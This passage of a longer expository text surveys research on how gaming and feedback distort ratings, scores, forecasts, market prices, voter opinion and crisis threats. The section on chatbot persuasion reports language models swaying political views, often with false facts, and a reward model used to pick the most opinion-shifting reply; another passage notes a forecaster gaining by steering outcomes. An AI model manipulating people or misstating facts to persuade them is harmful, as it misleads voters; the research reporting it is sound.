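A single buyer does better by using the scores fully, whatever the others do. If every buyer does this, they all end up with an error of 0.32 instead of the 0.29 they could have had. Frankel and Kartik give the example of colleges that use test scores. A college that gave the scores less weight would lose good students to its competitors without reducing coaching, so the colleges stay at the fixed point. Only a government, or an agreement among the colleges, could make them all give the scores less weight.

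A large platform has more influence over sellers than a small buyer does. Amazon can decide how much reviews affect a product's search ranking, and sellers will adjust. Voters are more like small buyers. No single voter can make a mayor polish her record less by paying less attention to it, and voters as a group have no way to commit to paying less attention before the next election.

### Hiding the weights

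Most scores combine several measures, and some measures are easier to game than others. A borrower can improve her credit score by spreading her spending over several cards, without becoming more likely to repay, but she can't quickly lengthen her credit history. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) asks how a scoring company should weight such measures to help lenders make accurate decisions.

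In his model, the company announces its weights and lenders see only the final score. The best rule usually gives some measures less weight than a lender would, to discourage gaming, and gives others more so that the score is still right on average. It reduces the weight most on measures that some borrowers can game much more easily than others. It also reduces the weight on measures that would be very accurate if nobody gamed them, because lenders would otherwise rely on them heavily and borrowers would work hard to improve them.

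A lender who saw the separate measures would restore the weights that suited her, and borrowers would go back to gaming. If the company shows her only the total, she can't reweight the measures. Withholding them is therefore a weak form of commitment, and Ball proves that it leaves less distortion than showing lenders everything. A lender who could commit to a decision rule would reduce distortion further.

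Even the best hidden weights can improve accuracy only slightly. Ball gives an example with two measures that would be equally accurate without gaming, but gaming ability varies twice as much on one as on the other. Solving this example shows that the best hidden weights reduce the average squared error by less than 1%. He also cites a field experiment by Daniel Björkegren and colleagues in which a decision rule that accounted for gaming did better than one that ignored it.

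### Pass or fail

Unlike buyers, who can respond to a rating a little or a lot, a bank must either make or refuse a loan, and voters must either keep or remove an official. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) shows that a more accurate test can lead to worse decisions when there are only two options.

Suppose a college admits an applicant only if her test score is high enough. Applicants can raise their scores through effort, which is easier for the able ones but teaches them nothing useful. Luck also affects the scores. A more precise test reduces the effect of luck, so at first it helps the college. But, as with the investor's reports on startups, precision also makes imitation more worthwhile. When the test is already very precise, further precision leads so many more weaker applicants to imitate the able ones that the college makes worse decisions.

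In Si and Zhou's example, ability is spread evenly between 5 and 15, and the college wants only applicants above 11. As luck disappears, the passing standard settles at about 7.8, and everyone above that makes the effort and passes. The college admits 72% of applicants but would rather have rejected about 45% of those it admits. It gets only about a third of the benefit of admitting exactly the right people.

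If applicants believed the college would enforce a minimum score of 11, only suitable ones would bother to reach it. But once the scores were in, anyone just below 11 would almost certainly be a good applicant who had worked hard and been unlucky, so the college would want to admit her too. Weaker applicants would expect this leniency and start trying. Si and Zhou prove that greater precision always helps a college that can commit to a high standard.

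They also find that the problem doesn't arise in models where rewards rise smoothly with reputation, or where two applicants compete for one place and the higher score wins. A contest between two candidates with comparable records should therefore be safer than the yes-or-no votes that Pennsylvania's judges face. But when an incumbent runs against a newcomer with no record, voters are again deciding whether the incumbent's record is good enough.

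### Crowding at the top

Scores can lose information even when everyone games them equally well, because most scales have a maximum. If gaming adds one star to every seller's rating on a five-star scale, sellers who deserved 3 and 3.5 get 4 and 4.5 and can still be told apart, but those who deserved 4, 4.5 and 5 all get 5.

Frankel and Kartik illustrate this with a two-grade scale. Suppose half of all sellers are good and get the top grade anyway. Poor sellers can fake it at a cost of 0.3, and being taken for a good seller with certainty is worth 1. At the fixed point, every seller has the top grade. Buyers treat each one as having an even chance of being good, which is still worth more to poor sellers than the cost of faking. The average squared error is 0.25, the same as with no grades. If buyers could commit to valuing the top grade at only 0.3 more than the lower one, poor sellers would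 have no reason to fake it. The error would fall to about 0.12, even though buyers would understate the difference between good and poor sellers.

Many online ratings are at or near the maximum. In early 2017, nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago received five stars. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and design. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for holiday homes.

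Ratings might have risen because freelancers got better, so Filippas and colleagues compared them with employers' written comments. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments became more positive, but star ratings rose much more. The researchers attribute more than half of the rise in ratings over six years to employers' lower standards. The true share would be higher if the comments had also become too generous.

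The platform had also begun asking employers for private feedback that neither freelancers nor other employers would see. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. The platform later asked for private scores out of ten, which fell over several months while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

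Employers had little reason to fear a bad review in return, because the platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time. Some told the platform that they feared other kinds of retaliation, and others said they didn't want to harm the freelancer. Filippas and colleagues argue that this reluctance reinforces itself. When most freelancers have five stars, a freelancer can lose work over a four-star rating, so considerate employers give five, which makes a four-star rating look even worse.

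A change by the platform supports this explanation. After ten months, it began publishing averages of the private scores. The scores started rising at once, although employers' written comments hardly changed. The scores were still nearly anonymous, so fear of an angry freelancer can't explain much of the rise. Employers became more generous when the scores they gave began to affect freelancers' careers.

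If 85% of freelancers get five stars, a five-star rating carries little information about any one of them. By Bayes' rule, it can raise an employer's belief that a freelancer is good from 50% to at most 59%. When only a third of freelancers had top ratings, a top rating could in principle have made the employer certain that a freelancer was good.

But ratings crowded near the top can still carry a lot of information, because a lower rating becomes a clear warning. Based on shares reported by Filippas and colleagues, about 5% of employers who publicly gave more than 4.75 stars said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, compared with about 57% of those who gave less. The public rating therefore carried about 0.19 bits of information about the private answer, more than the vote carried about officials in the first worked example. Buyers seem to understand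 such warnings. *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms* (Garg and Johari, 2018) cites research on eBay in which a seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative comment and shrank by 8% a week afterwards.

Garg and Johari also tested whether a platform can spread ratings out again. For 90 days in 2018, the same labour market added a question to its feedback form and varied the wording at random. Some employers rated the freelancer from 0 to 5, while others chose from a list of phrases, such as one running from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!". On the numerical scale, 80.6% of freelancers received the top mark, compared with fewer than 35.8% on the verbal scales. Employers may find it easier to withhold a phrase like "best possible" than a fifth star, because they can still call someone's work great.

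Random assignment shows that the wording caused the difference. Ratings on the new question also didn't rise during the test, whereas ratings on an earlier numerical scale had risen by about 0.3 stars over a similar period. But the new question was one of the private ones, and employers had also been candid in their private scores until the platform published them. The three-month test was too short to show whether employers would start to give "best possible" as freely as five stars once freelancers' work depended on the rating.

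### Bought praise

Sellers also raise their ratings by buying reviews. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied this trade on Amazon in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022). Sellers recruit customers in large private Facebook groups and pay them to buy a product and praise it. Research assistants joined the groups and recorded which products sellers were buying reviews for, and when. The researchers then tracked those products' ratings, prices and sales.

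Products gained ratings and reviews soon after their sellers began buying positive reviews, but the increase was short-lived. Evidence from a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy shows that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales, so buyers had not learned to discount them.

Some products that bought fake reviews already had many reviews and high ratings. But after sellers stopped buying, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. The researchers concluded that mostly low-quality products relied on fake reviews. Scores lose the most information in this case, where quality and gaming ability are negatively correlated. Fake reviews would do less harm if good new products used them to get noticed, as they use advertising.

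The design of a rating system affects how many fake reviews a seller needs to change a score. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, an open system for listing and rating AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users. A simple average offers little protection because the system accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Even if ratings were capped at 100, five or fewer perfect ratings would lift most agents above a high threshold. Using the median instead would limit the effect of a single extreme rating, but a seller with enough fake accounts could still shift it.

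### Securities built to a rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold investors claims on the payments. Credit rating agencies graded the claims, with AAA for the safest. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so a claim's grade limited who could buy it. The agencies also gave banks access to their rating software, so a bank could predict the rating of each possible pool and choose the cheapest one that would still get AAA, much as the mayor's staff choose the option with the highest predicted approval.

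The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Downgrades alone don't prove gaming, since house prices fell across the country and the agencies' models had badly underestimated that risk. But a bank that searches for the cheapest pool of loans that will pass a rating model will tend to find loans whose risk the model underestimates most.

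The agencies were also lenient, and the banks paid them for the ratings. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, securities built from pools of other debts. They found that a leading agency often made adjustments that gave AAA to a larger part of a security than its own model supported. The securities with the largest adjustments were later downgraded most severely.

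Ratings of ordinary company bonds had a much better record. For decades, companies with lower ratings had defaulted more often than companies with higher ones, even though these companies, like the banks, paid the agencies and wanted high ratings. A manufacturer can't quickly rearrange its factories and debts to suit a rating model, whereas a bank could try another pool of mortgages.

### Student evaluations and later learning

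At many universities, students rate their professors at the end of a course, and the ratings can affect promotion. Professors could earn high ratings by teaching well, marking generously, or teaching to the exam. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how much of what students learned lasted.

Scott Carrell and James West measured this at the US Air Force Academy in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010). The academy assigns students at random to professors in its core courses. All students in a course take the same exams and must take follow-up courses in subjects such as mathematics. A professor therefore can't get better results by attracting stronger students or setting an easier test.

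Professors whose students did unusually well in the first course got better evaluations, but those students tended to do worse in the follow-up courses. Less experienced professors were more likely to show this pattern, and Carrell and West suggest they may have taught more closely to the exam. On average, students gave lower ratings to professors whose teaching helped them more in later courses.

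The study covers one unusual institution, but Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari (2014) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to classes at random. Neither study shows that professors deliberately gamed their evaluations. Some may have believed that good exam results meant good teaching.

Students fill in course evaluations before they know how useful the course will be. If universities asked again a year later, students could judge a mathematics professor by how well they coped with the next course. A professor who wanted high ratings would then have more reason to teach what students would need later.

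## When opinion and policy follow each other

A mayor can change what people want, whereas a seller who buys praise changes only her score, not the product. Many residents have no firm view on a school merger until someone they trust takes a side, and for some of them that person is the mayor. If she took her side because a forecast predicted that residents would approve, she and the residents are following each other. She takes their support as a sign that the merger is wise, and they take her confidence the same way, though possibly none of them knows much about school mergers.

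### Forecasts that come true after publication

Economists met this problem when they tried to forecast the economy. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Two papers from 1954 answered him, one on prices by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one on elections by Herbert Simon. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of their argument. Let R(p) be the result that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast p. The forecast is right if:

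R(p) = p

Suppose the forecast and the result are both percentages, and a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. On a graph of results against forecasts, the curve starts on or above the diagonal line where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. The forecast at that point comes true even though everyone has heard it.

Suppose 52% of residents would support a parking charge without a published forecast, and each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% raises support by half a point. If the mayor's pollster publishes her private estimate of 52%, support rises to 53% and her forecast is wrong. To be accurate, she should publish 54%, which raises support by two points to 54%. If people were instead drawn to the losing side at the same rate, the accurate forecast would be a little over 51%.

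The pollster can work this out only if she knows how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that she must also know how much they will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in his model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

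A forecast can also come true and still carry little information. Suppose 30% of residents firmly support the charge, 30% firmly oppose it, and the other 40% join whichever side the forecast puts ahead. A published forecast of 70% support will come true, and so will a forecast of 30%. Neither figure shows what the 40% would have thought if the pollster had published nothing. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". He finds that when everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even where a correct private one is impossible.

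### Learning and steering

Machine-learning researchers study these effects as performative prediction, which means any prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there and the road fills up.

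Engineers usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. The pollster could similarly keep updating her forecast of support for the parking charge. After publishing 52% and observing 53%, she publishes 53%, observes 53.5%, and gradually approaches 54%. This works because each extra point in the forecast moves support by only half a point. If it moved support by more than a point, every correction would take her further from a forecast that comes true.

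A model is performatively stable when it predicts the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model would. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". A different model might still have made smaller errors if someone had used it from the start, because people would have reacted to it differently. They therefore distinguish two ways to predict well: learning more about people as they are, and steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

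Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a stable forecast may be worth little. He proves that a forecaster who keeps correcting for past errors and may choose at random between forecasts can always find predictions that are right on average, however people react. But in one of his examples, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast matches the chance it produces. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, but she predicts each event no better than she could predict a coin toss, with an average squared error of 0.25. If she had always forecast zero, the event would have happened only 1% of the time and her error would have been 0.01.

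The forecaster who always says zero has made people predictable without learning anything more about them. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* makes the general point that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy gains both by being right and by making the outcome easier to predict. So if a campaign can influence voters, its record of accurate forecasts is weak evidence that it understands them.

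### The central bank's reflection

The best-studied version of this problem is in central banking. A central bank sets interest rates to suit the state of the economy, which it can't observe directly. Market prices can help, because they combine what thousands of traders know. But traders make money by guessing what the bank will do, so prices also reflect those guesses. The economist Paul Samuelson compared a central bank that follows the markets to a monkey reacting to its reflection in a mirror.

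Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, call this the reflection problem. In their model, each trader has some information of her own and has also heard a story about the economy that every other trader has heard. The weight she puts on her own information is:

ξ = β(1 − wλ) ÷ (α + β(1 − wλ))

The symbols have these meanings:

- β is the precision of her own information, where higher precision means smaller errors.
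- α is the precision of the shared story.
- λ is the weight the bank puts on the average market view when it sets policy. The rest goes on outside information, such as unpublished surveys, which has precision γ.
- w is how much she cares about matching the bank's decision, as opposed to judging the economy correctly.

If the bank ignores the market, λ is zero and each trader weights her two sources by their precision. As λ rises, the bank's decision depends more on what other traders think. They have all heard the shared story, so it helps her predict their views, and she relies on it more than its accuracy justifies. This makes the average view less accurate, because averaging across thousands of traders cancels out their individual errors but not the error in the story they share.

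The table assumes that w, α and γ are all 1 and β is 2. The last column follows from Morris and Shin's formula for the bank's loss.

| Bank's weight on the market (λ) | Traders' weight on their own information (ξ) | Bank's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.63 (best with commitment) | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 (without commitment) | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
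| Almost 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 1.00 |

A bank that relies almost entirely on the market does about as badly as one that ignores it, because traders repeat the story and the bank then copies the traders. The bank does best when it gives the market a weight of 0.63, but it has to commit to this in advance. Otherwise the weight drifts to 0.71, because once traders have settled on their behaviour, the market view seems to deserve more than 0.63. If traders cared only about judging the economy correctly, ξ would stay at 0.67, and the bank could give the market a weight of 0.9 with an error of only 0.10.

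Morris and Shin also describe a solution. Suppose the bank knows the shared story, and traders weigh it equally with their own information. If the story implies an interest rate of 4% and the average market view is 3%, the bank can infer that the traders' own information points to 2%. Traders will expect the bank to make this correction, so its rule has to allow for their reaction. In one version of the model, the bank can make its error as small as it likes by putting a weight of more than 1 on the market view and a negative weight on what everyone already knew. It must still put a little weight on its own information, or the model no longer gives a single answer. Morris and Shin doubt that this is relevant to real policy, since market stories may come and go too quickly for a bank to build them into a rule.

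### Acting on prices

A central bank can also go wrong by responding too well to forecasts. Suppose it always does whatever will bring private forecasts of inflation to 2%. Forecasters who trust it will predict 2% in all conditions, so the bank can no longer use their predictions to decide what to do. Bernanke and Woodford showed in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997) that a strict policy of this kind is usually inconsistent with any equilibrium in which people forecast rationally. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but a central bank also needs its own explicit model of the economy.

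*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) describes a similar difficulty for company boards. Suppose a firm's shares would be worth $4 under a poor chief executive and $7 under an adequate one, and replacing a poor one would raise them to $7. The board wants to replace only a poor one. If investors expect it to succeed, the shares will trade at $7 in both cases, so the board can't tell from the price which kind of chief executive it has. The board can't wait for the price to fall to $4 either, because investors would know that such a fall would lead to a replacement, which would make the shares worth $7.

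The directors can still use the price if they know enough themselves to tell a poor chief executive from an adequate one. In the model, a decision-maker with fairly precise information can combine it with the price and act correctly. With less precise information, he may misread the price and intervene too often or too seldom. A decision-maker with poor information most needs the market's help, but he can't learn what he needs from the price, even though investors know the firm's condition perfectly.

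Bond and colleagues suggest watching several securities at once, or creating one that pays out if the board intervenes. The price of that security would show how much of the share price comes from an expected rescue. They also note that the problem disappears when intervention lowers a security's value, as when a regulator sells off a bank's assets cheaply. The security's price then falls steadily as the bank's condition worsens, so each price corresponds to one condition. In *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, Bond and Goldstein (2015) add that a government may sometimes do better by committing to rely less on market prices.

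A mayor can misread a lack of complaints in the same way. If few residents object to a proposed school merger, they may like it, or they may dislike it but assume she will drop it. Her pollster can distinguish these cases by also asking whether residents expect the merger to go ahead.

### What happened in bond markets

In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve began to put more emphasis on growth in the money supply. *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2005) cites research on how traders reacted to the weekly money figures. In the three years after the change, the variance of changes in the three-month Treasury bill rate over the 90 minutes around each announcement was more than 30 times as large as in the two years before. Traders had started to watch the figures with good reason, because the figures now affected policy, so the jump doesn't show that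 prices had become less informative.

In *Can more public information raise uncertainty*, Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) provide evidence closer to the theory. They studied forward guidance in seven countries where interest rates were already very low. Under forward guidance, a central bank tells markets where it expects rates to go. They measured how much two-year government bond yields moved in the two hours around economic news. If traders trust a bank that says rates won't change, they should react less to news.

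Dated guidance reaching more than 18 months ahead cut the response by about three quarters, while shorter guidance increased it. Ehrmann and colleagues explain this with a model in which guidance leads traders to rely less on their own information, so prices reveal less. Guidance that reaches far enough ahead makes up for this by removing most of the uncertainty about interest rates. Shorter guidance does not, so traders rely more heavily on public news.

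This supports the reflection problem only indirectly, because the study measured reactions to news, not how much information prices contained. Most of the long-range guidance was American, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between countries. With later years included, short-range guidance no longer increased the response in periods when the central bank was also buying bonds.

### From traders to voters

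Each part of Morris and Shin's model has a counterpart in the mayor's city.

| In the model | For the central bank | For the mayor |
|---|---|---|
| True state | Condition of the economy | What would serve residents best |
| Own information (β) | A trader's research | A resident's experience of buses and schools |
| Shared story (α) | The market's conventional wisdom | What the mayor, the parties and the press say |
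| Average view | Market prices | A poll or forecast of approval |
| Outside information (γ) | Unpublished surveys | Engineers' reports, exam results, bus timetables |
| Reliance on the average view (λ) | Weight on prices | Weight on approval |
| Wish to match the decision (w) | Profit from guessing the bank's next move | Benefit from guessing the mayor's next move |

The analogy is weakest in the last row. A trader who guesses the next interest rate correctly makes money, but a voter who guesses the mayor's next decision usually gains nothing. There are exceptions, such as a shopkeeper who might move before a parking charge begins. But if w is 0.1 for a typical resident, even a mayor with a λ of 0.9 lowers ξ only from 0.67 to 0.65. There is therefore little mathematical reason to think that voters stop using their own judgement just because officials follow polls.

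Voters may rely on the shared story for other reasons, such as saving effort or staying loyal to a party. In the model, this is like a rise in α. If residents treat what they hear from the mayor as four times as precise as before, ξ falls from 0.67 to 0.33, even if she ignores polls.

Politics may be worse than the model in one respect. In the model, the shared story contains some independent information about the economy, and traders know how accurate it is. The mayor's support for a merger may reflect only last month's forecast of what residents would like. Residents who mistake it for expert judgement are counting their own earlier opinion twice.

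The first row is also open to dispute. The condition of the economy is separate from what traders think of it. Some facts about the merger, such as how long the bus rides take, are also separate from opinion. But if political debate partly forms residents' interests, as the constructivists argue, there may be no fixed truth about whether the merger serves those interests, and so nothing for public opinion to drift away from.

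### Do voters follow their leaders?

*The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), by David Broockman and Daniel Butler, reports field experiments measuring how far politicians move opinion. American state legislators sent constituents official letters with randomly assigned content. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue, with or without much argument for it. A seemingly unrelated telephone survey found that voters often adopted the position they had read, even when the legislator had barely justified it. Voters who had held the opposite view did not think less of their legislator for disagreeing.

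Random assignment makes this good evidence that the letters changed people's minds, though most voters had probably thought less about these issues than about abortion or immigration.

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) reached a similar conclusion from surveys that interviewed the same people several times during a campaign. When an issue became prominent, people seldom switched to the candidate who shared their view. More often, they learned where their preferred candidate stood and then adopted that position. The evidence is observational, but the repeated interviews help to show whether people's views or their candidate preferences changed first. Lenz did find that voters judged politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy. That fits with the value of outcome feedback in models of pandering, since leaders can't change results just by taking a position on them.

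These findings make approval harder to forecast. If the mayor is popular, a poll taken before she announces the merger will understate support for it afterwards, and that later support will partly reflect her own popularity. She also has less need to pander than the models predict. If her supporters will come to back whatever she proposes, she can keep their support whether she follows her engineers' advice or ignores it.

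Experience can still outweigh what leaders say, as it did with Stockholm's congestion charge.

### Persuasion by chatbot

A chatbot can answer each voter's objections, while a legislator's letter gives everyone the same few paragraphs. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people's views by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

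The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than one point. But the facts were often wrong. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts.

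The researchers also used forecasts to choose the chatbot's replies. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added about 2.3 points to the effect of open models, and it made a small open model that anyone could run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024. The gain for leading commercial models was well under one point on average. A chatbot can run this kind of test at every turn of every conversation, whereas the mayor tested her descriptions of the parking charge once.

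*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

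The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A campaign can't easily match the AI by hiring better canvassers, since none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies was reliably better than the AI.

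Changing support for a candidate is harder than changing a view on policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during election campaigns in several countries. In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might differ in a real campaign because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

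A campaign must also get voters to talk to its chatbot. If one voter in ten had a conversation that moved her by ten points, average opinion would shift by one point, and about 0.4 points of that shift would remain a month later. That could decide a close race, but the opposing side could use a chatbot too, and each person in these experiments heard only one side.

Whether this makes public opinion less informative depends on what people learn. A voter who hears accurate facts about bus times from a chatbot can better judge the merger. But if thousands of voters get the same selection of facts from one model, they share its mistakes, and those won't cancel out in a poll, just as the error in the shared story didn't cancel out in market prices. The mistakes may also favour one side. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that chatbots were less accurate when they supported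 right-wing positions.

### Opinion that started as a forecast

Karpas reports that Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who has studied campaign technology since 1996, fears that leaders who repeat simulated opinion to the public would create a shared reality that has "at its core artificiality". She believes political leaders have much influence over what the public thinks about, so their mistaken beliefs about public opinion could distort that opinion.

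How far the error grows depends on how closely people follow their leaders. Suppose residents who judged the merger only by experience would give it 40% support. Each month the mayor's staff forecast support with a language model, and she speaks about the merger with matching enthusiasm. Residents give three quarters of the weight to what she says and a quarter to their own experience. If the forecasts are accurate, any early mistake fades and support settles at 40%. If they are always four points too high, it settles at 52%:

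0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 56 = 52

The forecast is then 56%. Her staff check it against a survey of real residents, get 52%, and correctly conclude that the model is off by four points. But the model has also helped move opinion by 12 points, turning a minority into a majority.

The drift is much smaller if residents are less trusting. If they give half the weight to their own experience, support settles at 44%, and if they give it nine tenths, support stays below 41%. Residents who learned where the mayor's enthusiasm came from could also discount it. Nobody has measured these weights over repeated rounds, and the letters and chatbot conversations in the experiments were mostly single events.

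Surveying more residents after the mayor has spoken would not reveal the drift, because 52% of them really would support the merger. Her staff could survey residents before she takes a position, or compare those who have heard her with those who have not. They could also look at evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as exam results and the length of the bus ride.

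## Threats between states and the cost of backing down

When the mayor's residents judge her, the result matters mainly inside the city. When a national leader is in a dispute with another country, that country's government is also watching, and it needs to know whether she will really fight. If her own voters would punish her for making a public threat and then backing down, she has a reason not to threaten unless she means it. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. The foreign government learns about her intentions from her willingness to risk it, even before any vote takes place.

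### How a public threat can show resolve

A bare statement proves little, because a leader who would back down has just as much reason to promise a fight as one who would not. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a contest of endurance that gets round this problem:

1. Two leaders want the same thing, such as an island. Each knows how willing she is to fight for it, but not how willing the other is.
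2. At every moment, each can attack, back down or escalate, for instance by moving troops or making a stronger public demand.
3. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the more a leader's own public will punish her for backing down.
4. Leaders who don't much want to fight therefore give up early, while retreat is still cheap. Each further step by a leader who stays in is evidence that she is resolute.
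5. Eventually the cost of retreat may exceed the cost of war. If one leader reaches this point first, the other knows that she won't back down and can decide whether the island is worth a war. If both reach it, they fight.

Escalation can reveal that a leader was resolute all along, or it can make her fight for something she would once have given up. In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Once a crisis has begun, visible differences in military strength have no direct effect on which side backs down. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than dictatorships can.

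### Who holds the forecast

All this changes if a leader can predict how her public will react. The following example simplifies by holding the opponent's response fixed.

An irresolute leader would rather lose the island than fight for it. If she makes no threat, she gains and loses nothing. If she threatens, the opponent yields half the time, and she gains 5. Otherwise the opponent challenges her, and she can either fight and lose 9 or back down and incur an audience cost, which is equally likely to be 2 or 10.

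Suppose she finds out which audience cost she faces only after the opponent challenges her. If it is 2, she backs down and loses 2. If it is 10, she fights and loses 9. Her average loss is 5.5, which is more than the 5 she would gain if the opponent yielded, so she doesn't bluff. Only resolute leaders, who would fight anyway, make threats, so the opponent can believe every threat.

With a private forecast, an irresolute leader knows the audience cost before she decides whether to make a threat. If it is 10, she stays quiet. If it is 2, she bluffs, because a bluff gains her 1.5 on average. If half of all leaders are resolute, then out of every 100, 50 make sincere threats and 25 bluff, so the share of threats that are sincere falls from 100% to 67%.

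The forecast needn't be very accurate. In this example, she should act on a forecast of a low cost if it is more than 57% likely to be right. The threshold is this low because she was close to bluffing even without a forecast.

A private forecast can also prevent wars. Suppose the opponent yields 60% of the time. An irresolute leader with no forecast would now take the risk, and if she then found that her audience cost was 10, she would fight a war she didn't want.

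| Opponent yields | Leader's information | Irresolute leaders who threaten | Threats that are sincere | Irresolute leaders who end up fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No forecast | None | 100% | None |
| 50% | Private forecast | Half | 67% | None |
| 60% | No forecast | All | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | Private forecast | Half | 67% | None |

If the forecast is public, the opponent knows whether a leader faces the high or the low cost of backing down. Every threat from a high-cost leader is sincere, but half the threats from low-cost leaders are bluffs. The opponent can therefore resist low-cost leaders more often, and bluffing would no longer be worthwhile if it yielded to fewer than two in seven of their threats. When only the leader has the forecast, the opponent can't tell which threats are doubtful, so it can discourage bluffing only by resisting all leaders, including those who will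 fight.

It therefore matters who holds the forecast. A foreign ministry can read the same published polls as the leader's staff and ask a language model the same questions, which would bring both sides closer to the case where the forecast is public. But the staff may also have private polls, and they know how the leader plans to explain a retreat. A leader with a high audience cost would gain by publishing her forecast, so an opponent that knew she had one might take her silence as a sign that the cost is low.

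### When audience costs are too small

In the example, where the opponent yields half the time, any known audience cost above 5 stops an irresolute leader from bluffing. Above 9, it would also make her fight if she had already made a threat. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, find similar thresholds in a model of a state trying to deter an attack. In the middle range, the threat of punishment separates resolute states from irresolute ones, and no state is actually punished. War can become more likely on either side of that range. If audience costs are too low, challengers sometimes test a state they suspect of bluffing and find that it was resolute. If audience costs are very high, states that would otherwise have given way fight instead.

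Sawada and colleagues propose a way for states with low audience costs to signal resolve. Before a state knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it passes a law or sets up an automated system that ties a visible action, such as a military exercise, to how resolute it later turns out to be. The exercise then only has to be visible, whereas without the rule it would have to be expensive enough to deter an irresolute state that wants to look tough. If the state is more likely than not to be resolute, the cheapest rule is to hold the exercise only when it is irresolute, so that not holding one signals resolve.

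This is another use of commitment, and it has a familiar weakness. Someone has to measure the state's resolve and apply the rule, and a government that turns out irresolute will want to interfere.

### Why the punishment is hard to see

Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, explains the severe problems with testing the theory by checking whether leaders who made threats and then backed down lost office. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down avoid that punishment, so the historical record lacks the cases in which it would have been heaviest.

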